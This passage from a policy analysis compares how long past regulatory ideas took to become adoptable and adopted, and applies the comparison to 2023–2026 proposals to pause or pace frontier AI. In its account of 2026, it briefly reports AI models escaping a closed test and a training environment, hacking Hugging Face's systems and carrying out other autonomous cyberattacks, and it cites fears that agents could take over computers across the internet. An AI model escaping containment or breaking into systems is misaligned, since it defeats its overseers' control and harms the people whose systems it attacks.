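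Governments mostly acted separately. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practicing medicine illegally, and China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The US Congress had already used its annual spending law in December 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such work, and it has repeatedly renewed the restriction. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions. An academy commission reported in 2020 that heritable editing was not ready for use, and a World Health Organization committee recommended ways to oversee it in 2021. Many countries ban heritable editing, but they have made no joint commitment, and a clinic can look for a country without a ban.

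Berg predicted in 2004 that the Asilomar approach would fail for editing the human germ line. He thought it had worked for recombinant DNA because scientists settled the matter before lasting opposition formed, but that the newer disputes involved commercial interests and deep moral disagreement. Both are already present in AI development.

### Stopping work and deciding what comes next

| Date | Recombinant DNA rules | Gain-of-function funding pause | Genome editing moratorium |
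|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | July 1974 | January 2012, as a voluntary halt | March 2015 |
| Worked-out design | February 1975, on a generous reading | October 2014 | March 2019, on a generous reading |
| Official consideration | February 1975 at the latest | October 2014 at the latest | March 2019, by the NIH |
| Adoption | February 1975, as interim rules | October 2014 | Not adopted internationally |
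| Entry into force | February 1975 | October 2014 | Not in force |
| Lead time | 7 months | 2 years 9 months | 4 years |
| Waiting time | 1 day | None | More than 7 years so far |

The voluntary halts of 1974 and 2012 don't fit these dates well, because researchers could adopt them without government action. Both began as soon as researchers announced them. The funding pause of 2014 started just as quickly, since the White House needed no new law to stop making grants.

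Ending a halt usually took much longer than planned. The 60-day halt of 2012 lasted a year, and the 120 days that officials had in 2025 to write new rules became more than 14 months. The 1974 moratorium ended on schedule, probably because the letter in which Berg and his colleagues called for it also asked for the meeting and the NIH committee. They also had a much narrower set of experiments to deal with than officials did in 2025.

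The American pauses took effect quickly because the government controlled the funding, but they covered only research it funded. Frontier AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a government could not stop it by withholding grants.

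## The AI slowdown idea from 2023 to December 2026

In 2026, two frontier AI companies slowed part of their own work without a government order. OpenAI suspended some training in August, and Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed its next model. Neither company stopped in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Since then their leaders have come to support pacing, which is less demanding for them than a general pause, but no government has committed to either.

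### The March 2023 letter

People had suggested holding AI back before 2023. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* magazine for giving up technologies too dangerous to develop, including intelligent robots. In December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace published an essay urging people who worried about AI to take slowing it down seriously. But neither proposed both a specific halt and a body to carry it out. If the first public statement of the idea has to include both, the idea dates from the 2023 letter.

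The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent experts could audit. The signers included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

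No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. His criticism had some merit, because the signers wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify one. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit anyone to slowing down. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

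### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

The next prominent appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, asked for much more. Published in October 2025, it called for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Like the 2023 letter, the statement did not include a design for the policy it demanded.

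Within weeks, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use existing safe systems. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, and wrote the draft without waiting for a government to ask for one. Unlike the IAEA, the institute has no member states that could adopt its text.

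In mid-2026, AI companies still disagreed about slowing down. In June, Anthropic published a post on keeping the option to slow or pause development, and OpenAI took a different view. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Most earlier pressure had come from outside the companies, whereas these employees were closer to the decisions and their employers needed to retain them.

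### The incident of July 2026

Also in July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was a *warning shot*, a focusing event that reveals a larger future danger without being a global catastrophe. Anthropic and Meta disclosed autonomous hacks by their own models around the same time, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), although those models already had internet access.

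On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (2026). Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

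OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause both to the incident and to early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI could have slowed down because of Astra alone, so the incident's contribution is hard to measure. The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long, and OpenAI had released it and an updated version by November.

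Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But he pointed out that AI companies had no formal agreement to follow such rules. The closest things to one were a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body to test them.

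### Amodei's case for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (*recursive self-improvement*). The second was the Hugging Face incident, which he admitted had hurt nobody and caused little economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

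He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

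Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second step needs other companies, and it needs help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Other company leaders moved in the same direction. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Musk again publicly supported slowing down, according to chatbot subscribers who sued that month. The Associated Press reported their claim that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, had reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

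### What the companies announced on November 30

On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

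The delay was at least six weeks, into January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the abilities of later models.

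Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Anthropic's own delay is a pause, but Amodei objects to stopping frontier development as a whole. Companies have so far accepted only narrow halts whose scope and length they choose themselves.

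OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal the same day in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that companies should limit how far its abilities exceed those of people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

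Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. This measure is simple but could miss some dangerous progress, since reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

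| Date | Event | Months since the 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | 31 |
| November 2025 | Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 32 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's post on the option to slow or pause | 39 |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* letter and the Hugging Face incident | 40 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 41 |
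| September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | 42 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's call for shared limits | 44 |

### Did a pause make sense in 2023?

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal to slow down made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 show many of the behaviors that worry researchers, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The biologists of 1974 also had trouble using their halt to study the hazards.

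This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about rules and institutions. The 2023 letter called on laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety standards and arrange independent audits. Amodei's first two steps, proposed three and a half years later, are much the same. Companies and governments could have worked on both in 2023 with the models they had, without a pause.

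### Is pacing enough?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so it probably could not slow down for long enough without an international agreement. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

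His group also estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay in the group's model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

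The six-week delay gains so little because the company's other research continues, and pretraining can use the results when it starts. A waiting period does more because it interrupts recursive self-improvement itself with each new model. The group warns that its figures are very uncertain and that its model probably slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. Its estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies keep observing them throughout AI's takeoff, which no company has promised to do.

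Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks can matter a great deal to a company's market position but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

The main disagreement is about how hard alignment is. The American lead and some cooperation among companies might provide enough time if alignment needs a year or two of extra work, but not if it needs many years. Nobody has a reliable way to settle this. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, sides with the pessimists. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026), he calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and says the company's effort to lead by example also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence.

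### Self-interest and competition

Other critics question the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Suspicious readers can also point to the timing, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay. A company near the front could also gain if its rivals agreed not to overtake it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

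But Anthropic delayed its model without any promise that others would wait. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". The companies described these sacrifices themselves, and outsiders can't easily check their accounts. Even so, self-interest wouldn't make the proposal wrong. DuPont expected to profit from CFC substitutes when it supported limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol still worked.

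Competition is a more serious problem. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, which is why Altman and Brockman want shared rules. President Trump has opposed slowing down because a country that does so alone may lose its lead. Amodei answers that the United States can hold China back in other ways, such as export controls on chips, and can take reasonable precautions without losing its lead. That may be true of delays of weeks or months, but the argument doesn't extend to the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

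### What the American and Chinese governments have said

Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press. On September 29, he brought technology executives to the White House to sign an accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, and refers vaguely to future laws.

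The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and contains no commitment to slow down. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord endorsed a version of the first step in Amodei's plan, but the other two steps depend much more on governments.

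Trump's tone then softened, but his policy changed little. In early November, Reuters quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Talks with China have moved in a similar way. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an admiring article for an advocacy group, reports that in May Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed working together on AI guardrails. During Xi's state visit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details.

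In its account of that meeting, China said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Earlier in November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. That month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

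Neither government has publicly agreed to slow frontier AI development. Both have started with communication, which was also the easiest part of nuclear arms control in 1963.

### Public opinion

Most Americans think AI is moving too quickly. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which Labow (2026) summarizes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, about 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control. A similar share wanted it to protect workers. The detailed answers on speed were less evenly divided than the politics might suggest:

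| View of the pace of AI development | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% |
| About right | 27% |
| Too slow | 8% |

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that concern about speed crosses party lines. Just under half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, although it is Trump's main reason for not slowing down. Two-thirds disapproved of how he was handling AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

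These answers put some kind of slowdown inside the Overton window for many politicians. But they don't measure how many people would accept a particular rule, especially one that raised prices or delayed a medical treatment. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast because it threatens truck drivers' jobs may want different limits from someone who fears losing control of it. The November votes against data centers are even weaker evidence of support for a slowdown, because opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water and air pollution.

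The politics may soon change. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) describes growing calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI. In 1989, a new president and a new Senate leader made it possible to adopt sulfur permits. But Trump remains president and can veto bills.

### Which of the five dates has AI reached?

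The answer depends on whether a pause and pacing are the same idea. Because they impose different duties on developers, they need separate dates:

| Date | General pause | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| First public statement | March 2023 | July 2026 at the latest |
| Worked-out design | November 2025, on a generous reading | Company outlines only, November 2026 |
| Official consideration | Not clearly reached | Not clearly reached |
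| Adoption | Not reached | Not reached |
| Entry into force | Not reached | Not reached |
| Lead time so far | 3 years 8 months | 5 months |

The November 2025 date is generous because the draft treaty would last much longer than the six months the letter requested and would need a new international system to enforce it. The treaty's core duty is still to stop making more dangerous systems. Amodei calls his text an early outline, and OpenAI's text has no numbers.

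The date of official consideration is the hardest to judge. Governments have discussed testing, guardrails and incident reporting, and Trump has publicly rejected slowing down. Eisenhower's discussion of a nuclear test moratorium with his National Security Council in May 1954 counts as official consideration because he and his advisers weighed the measure itself. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly described a similar discussion of a general pause or a binding limit on the pace of AI. One could have happened in private, as it did with the bank rescue in 2008.

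The companies' own delays don't fill this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic, like the biologists in 1974, could act as soon as they decided to, but each can also resume whenever it likes. Neither a general pause nor pacing is clearly adoptable yet, so the lead time for each is still running.

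## What made lead times short or long

Neither a general pause nor pacing has finished its lead time, but 21 ideas in other fields have, and governments adopted 19 of them. Their median lead time was 2 years 9 months. The median waiting time was 2 years among the 18 adopted ideas for which it is known. Lead times ranged from zero to as much as 27 years, and waiting times from zero to almost 38 years.

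The ideas appear below in rough order of lead time. A dagger (†) marks a design date that rests on a generous reading.

| Idea | First public statement | Worked-out design | Official consideration | Adoption | Entry into force | Lead time | Waiting time | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, US | Sept 2008 | Sept 2008† | By Apr 2008, in private | Oct 2008 | Oct 2008 | Days | 13 days | Failure of Lehman Brothers |
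| Cyber incident reporting, US | By Mar 2020 | Mar 2020† | Mar 2020 | Mar 2022 | Pending | None | 2 years | SolarWinds breach, in part |
| Baruch Plan | Mar 1946 | Mar 1946 | June 1946 | Never | Never | 3 months | Never adopted | Hiroshima |
| Recombinant DNA rules, US | July 1974 | Feb 1975† | By Feb 1975 | Feb 1975 | Feb 1975 | 7 months | 1 day | None |
| Kigali Amendment | By 2009 | 2009 | 2009 | Oct 2016 | Jan 2019 | Under 1 year | About 7 years | None |
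| Layered distancing, US | Nov 2005 | Feb 2007 | Nov 2005 | Mar 2020 | Mar 2020 | 15 months | 13 years | COVID-19 |
| Consumer bureau, US | Summer 2007 | Mar 2009† | June 2009 | July 2010 | July 2011 | About 2 years | 13 months | Financial crisis |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Mar 1960 | Apr 1962† | Apr 1962 | June 1963 | June 1963 | 2 years 1 month | 14 months | Cuban missile crisis |
| Pandemic Agreement | Nov 2020 | Feb 2023 | Dec 2021 | May 2025 | Pending | 2 years 3 months | 2 years 3 months | COVID-19 |
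| Nuclear notification | By July 1982 | Jan 1985 | 1982 | Sept 1986 | Oct 1986 | About 2½ years | 20 months | Chernobyl |
| Gain-of-function pause, US | Jan 2012 | Oct 2014 | By Oct 2014 | Oct 2014 | Oct 2014 | 2 years 9 months | None | Laboratory accidents |
| Revised health regulations | May 1995 | 1998† | May 1995 | May 2005 | June 2007 | About 3 years | About 7 years | SARS |
| Partial test ban | Apr 1959 | Aug 1962 | Apr 1959 | July 1963 | Oct 1963 | 3 years 4 months | 11 months | Cuban missile crisis, in part |
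| Genome editing moratorium | Mar 2015 | Mar 2019† | Mar 2019 | Not adopted | Not in force | 4 years | Over 7 years so far | Birth of gene-edited twins |
| Comprehensive test ban | Apr 1954 | Late 1958† | May 1954 | Sept 1996 | Pending | Under 5 years | Almost 38 years | Castle Bravo, for the proposal |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | Apr 1983† | 1975 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | About 9 years | 4 years 5 months | Ozone hole, in part |
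| Carbon permits, EU | By 1988 | Oct 2001 | Mar 2000 | Oct 2003 | Jan 2005 | About 13 years | 2 years | None |
| Carbon tax, Finland | 1975 to 1977 | By Jan 1990 | By Jan 1990 | By Jan 1990 | Jan 1990 | At most 13 to 15 years | Uncertain | None |
| Nuclear assistance | Mid-1960s | Jan 1984 | Mid-1960s | Sept 1986 | Feb 1987 | Almost 20 years | 32 months | Chernobyl |
| Sulfur permits, US | 1966 | July 1989 | Early 1989 | Oct 1990 | Jan 1995 | About 23 years | 15 months | None |
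| Deposit insurance, US | By 1886 | 1886† | By 1913 | June 1933 | Jan 1934 | At most 27 years | At least 20 years | Banking crisis |

Policy ideas that became adoptable quickly were not always adopted quickly. Layered distancing became adoptable in 15 months but was not adopted for another 13 years. Sulfur permits took 23 years to become adoptable and passed 15 months later.

Lead times were shortest for ideas that began close to government. Officials proposed five of the first six ideas in the table, and the other, the recombinant DNA rules, came from scientists whose main funder was ready to adopt them. The pollution taxes and permits came from economists and mostly took more than a decade to become adoptable. Part of this pattern follows from the definition, since a government is already considering anything it proposes. But officials also know which body can act, and they can assign staff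 to write the text. Official proposals can still stall, as when the IAEA's members started on nuclear assistance in the mid-1960s and then dropped it for more than a decade.

Most of the other common explanations concern waiting time.

### How many parties must agree

Trade talks tend to take longer when they involve more partners or more than one region. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose timed 88 regional trade agreements from the announcement of talks to the announcement of a deal, which took 28 months on average. They estimated that doubling the number of partners cuts the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal by about 36% (the coefficient for the logarithm of the number of partners is −0.642, and 2^−0.642 is about 0.64). Having partners from more than one region cuts the rate by about half.

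World trade rounds also seem to have taken longer when there were more participants. In 1949, 13 participants finished a round in 4 months, while the round that ended in 1994 had 123 participants and took 91 months. But 38 participants finished a round in 7 months in 1951, and 26 took 22 months a decade later. The later rounds also covered much more than tariffs, so the number of participants doesn't fully explain their length.

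Among the 21 ideas, the number of parties is a poor guide to lead time. Deposit insurance needed only one country's legislature and took 47 years from the first bill, while dozens of governments agreed on the nuclear conventions five months after Chernobyl. The number of countries a treaty needs to take effect doesn't reliably predict how long that will take either. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers 50 treaties. The 29 on intellectual property needed an average of 8 countries, and the other 21 needed an average of 22. Yet the median time from agreement to entry into force was 3.6 years for the intellectual property treaties and 1.9 years for the others.

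### Whether an institution already exists

The IAEA's role after Chernobyl is the best evidence that an existing institution saves time. Without one, even a costly attack can lead to very little international governance, as WannaCry did. In May 2017, this malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. Chatham House puts the worldwide cost at around $8 billion. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks afterward, but Chatham House says so little was done internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.

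But institutions often fail to produce agreement. The UN had an atomic energy commission ready for the Baruch Plan, yet the plan was never adopted, and WHO's members are still negotiating the Pandemic Agreement's annex. Governments can work around an institution that is stuck. Supporters of a land mine ban negotiated outside the UN's usual disarmament forum and finished in 14 months, according to The Option Space.

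Whether an institution speeds up talks may depend on their subject. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, talks were longer on security but shorter on other subjects. This only partly tests an institution's effect, because an organization can host talks without proposing anything. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the IAEA's success with accident reporting would carry over to arms control.

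### Whether a text already exists

If existing texts speed up a response, governments should act sooner after a crisis when a draft predates it. Twelve of the cases, with the two nuclear conventions counted as one, allow a rough comparison:

| Idea | What existed before the crisis | Time from crisis to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Layered distancing | Full guidance | About 2 months |
| Deposit insurance | Full bills | 3 months |
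| Nuclear conventions | Guidelines | 5 months |
| Partial test ban | Full draft | 9 months |
| Revised health regulations | Draft that worked badly in trials | 26 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Proposal by three governments | 28 months |
| Bank rescue | List of options | 18 days |
| Gain-of-function pause | Earlier voluntary halt | 4 months |
| Hotline | Outline | 8 months |
| Cyber incident reporting | Recommendation | 15 months |
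| Consumer bureau | Essay | 22 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | Nothing | 64 months |

If the nuclear conventions are counted separately, the median is 5 months for the seven ideas with a text and 11½ months for the six without one. The sample is so small that moving one or two cases between the groups could change the result. The clearest exception is the bank rescue, which officials adopted fastest of all even though they had only a list of options. They needed a short law giving them money and broad discretion, which is much easier to write quickly than a treaty.

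A state can save much of the work of drafting a law by copying another state's text. California passed a law in 1931 that let manufacturers set minimum retail prices, and 20 states copied it closely. Ten of them copied two serious typographical errors, according to a study quoted in Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969).

### Verification, cost and substitutes

Disputes over verification held up the comprehensive test ban in the early 1960s, but governments took almost thirty years to adopt the ban after seismologists could meet the American standard of 1963. Governments adopted the health regulations even though they don't penalize countries that conceal outbreaks. Verification seems to matter most when rivals give up something of military value, and even then it isn't enough to get a proposal adopted.

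Cost to powerful interests explains more of the long waits. It fits the repeated failure of carbon pricing in Congress, the large banks' fight against deposit insurance and the dispute over sharing vaccines. Designers can reduce the opposition by compensating those who would lose, as Congress did with free sulfur permits. A time limit may help too. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample, agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one or with an otherwise short term. Negotiators may choose short terms for easier subjects, so the time limit may not cause all the difference.

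Still, governments have not agreed on a genome editing moratorium, although few powerful companies would lose much from one. Congress created the consumer bureau within 13 months of the idea becoming adoptable, even though lenders objected.

A random sample of American policy disputes also casts doubt on the idea that the richest side usually wins. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues sampled organizations from federal lobbying records, weighted toward the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. The researchers followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years. Among the issues where the sides could be compared, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47% of the time. Wealthy groups often faced other wealthy groups or worked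 alongside poor ones.

Defending an existing policy was a much bigger advantage than having more resources. Policy was unchanged on almost 7 in 10 issues after two years and on 6 in 10 after four. Even when the side seeking change had far more resources, it got some change on only 5 of 12 issues. But Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy may reflect earlier victories by the same powerful interests, so their results don't show that money is unimportant.

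Substitutes make it easier to give something up. They helped with CFCs and high-sulfur coal, and underground nuclear testing replaced testing in the atmosphere. The danger is that a substitute can let the larger problem continue, as underground testing did with the arms race. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because substitutes made CFCs easier to regulate, but the prospect of regulation also revived work on substitutes.

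### The size of the shock

COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as SARS, but countries took more than twice as long to agree on a response. The Option Space points out that the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that Chernobyl had already prompted governments to fill the most obvious gaps in the law. Several of the 21 ideas, including sulfur permits and the Kigali Amendment, needed no sudden shock.

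American budgets show a similarly loose link between events and policy. *Policy Punctuations*, a draft book chapter on federal spending since the Second World War, finds that yearly changes in program spending include a great many tiny ones, a few enormous ones and few in between, rather than the bell curve that many small, independent adjustments would produce. The enormous changes don't follow outside events in any simple way. The chapter explains the pattern mainly by friction, meaning that institutions resist pressure for a long time and then change a great deal at once. If so, a moderate shock after years of pressure could change policy more than a bigger shock without that buildup.

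Attention to an issue is also a weak predictor of policy change when taken alone. In the lobbying study, the correlation between the two was 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Two published lists of conditions

The Option Space lists five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to produce an international agreement. Chatham House lists four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance. Two conditions appear on both lists, though in different words:

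| Condition | Source | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions or procedures | Both | Nuclear conventions | Pandemic Agreement |
| Aligned incentives | Both | Montreal Protocol | Hard to test |
| Solutions ready to use | The Option Space | Nuclear conventions | Bank rescue |
| Clear cause | The Option Space | Nuclear conventions | Montreal Protocol |
| Harm across borders | The Option Space | Nuclear conventions | Pandemic Agreement |
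| Framing as a shared crisis | Chatham House | Bank rescue | Kigali Amendment |
| Concentrated, legitimate authority | Chatham House | Gain-of-function pause | Nuclear conventions |

Aligned incentives are probably the most important condition on either list and the hardest to use for prediction, because once governments agree, an analyst can always conclude that their incentives were aligned. The condition is useful only if analysts can check it beforehand, for example by asking which companies would lose money and whether anyone will compensate them.

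Neither list includes verification, perhaps because few of the crises they draw on required limits on a rival's weapons. Chatham House adds that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting solutions if it harms all the major powers equally. Chernobyl doesn't fit this well, because it harmed the Soviet Union and its European neighbors far more than the United States.

Both lists come from a few well-known cases. The Option Space chose some of its cases because people in AI governance often mention them, and it calls its conditions "a rough map" rather than a predictive model. Chatham House relied on three crises, published research and expert interviews.

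### How policies spread and whether rejected ones return

When one government adopts a policy, it can become easier for others to adopt it. Walker argues that state officials look for a similar place where a program has already worked. In 1945, New Jersey's governor wanted more time to study a ban on job discrimination but felt unable to wait once New York had passed one.

Even so, policies spread slowly. Walker traced 88 programs that at least 20 states had adopted. Programs from 1870–1899 took an average of 52.3 years to spread from the first state to the last, while those from 1930–1966 took 25.6. The time to reach the first 20 states fell much less, from 22.9 years to 18.4. Better communication among officials therefore seems to have helped late adopters more than early ones. Some of the speedup is only apparent, because the newer programs had not yet reached all of the slowest states.

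Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, extended the data to more than 180 policies. They criticize Walker for scoring states that had not adopted a policy as if they had adopted it when the last adopter did. Their own measure divides the number of policies a state adopts in a given period by the number it could have adopted. They also recount a 1973 objection, based on 12 policy areas, that adoption speeds vary so much between policies that an average may mean little. Lead times for the 21 ideas also vary so much that their average may mean little.

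Rejected policy ideas often don't return. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Chance largely decides very close votes, so comparing narrow wins with narrow losses is close to an experiment. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Most of the comebacks happened within the first few decades. Freitas-Groff thinks the gap lasts mainly because people stop paying attention after the vote.

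Local votes on land conservation look more encouraging. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Pearson-Merkowitz and colleagues, 2023) found that towns where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more votes on the subject than towns where one barely passed, and approved about 0.28 more measures. The researchers conclude that voters often reverse an initial defeat. The two studies are compatible, since a local campaign that is still organized can try again within a few years.

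### What the 21 ideas leave out

The comparison's most serious weakness is that it includes too many successes. Governments adopted 19 of the 21 ideas, or 90%, while policy changed on only about 40% of the randomly chosen lobbying issues within four years. Even the lobbying sample excludes issues that nobody was working on. The trade and state studies have the same bias, because Moser and Rose included only signed agreements and Walker only programs that had reached 20 states.

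Ideas that never became adoptable are harder still to count, because they leave no bill, vote or treaty text. If there were ten such ideas alongside the 21 that became adoptable, the median lead time would rise from 2 years 9 months to nine years, the Montreal Protocol's lead time and the 16th shortest of the 31.

Lead times also depend on the start date chosen. Counting from the IAEA's abandoned work of the mid-1960s lengthens the lead time for nuclear notification from about 2½ years to almost 20. The median for all 21 ideas rises only to about 3 years, but medians for small groups can change much more. The three ideas for pricing pollution have lead times of about 13, 14 and 23 years, using the middle of Finland's range, so their median is 14. Dating Finland's carbon tax from Pigou's 1920 book raises its lead time to 70 years and the group's median to 23.

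## Which parts of an AI slowdown are ready to adopt

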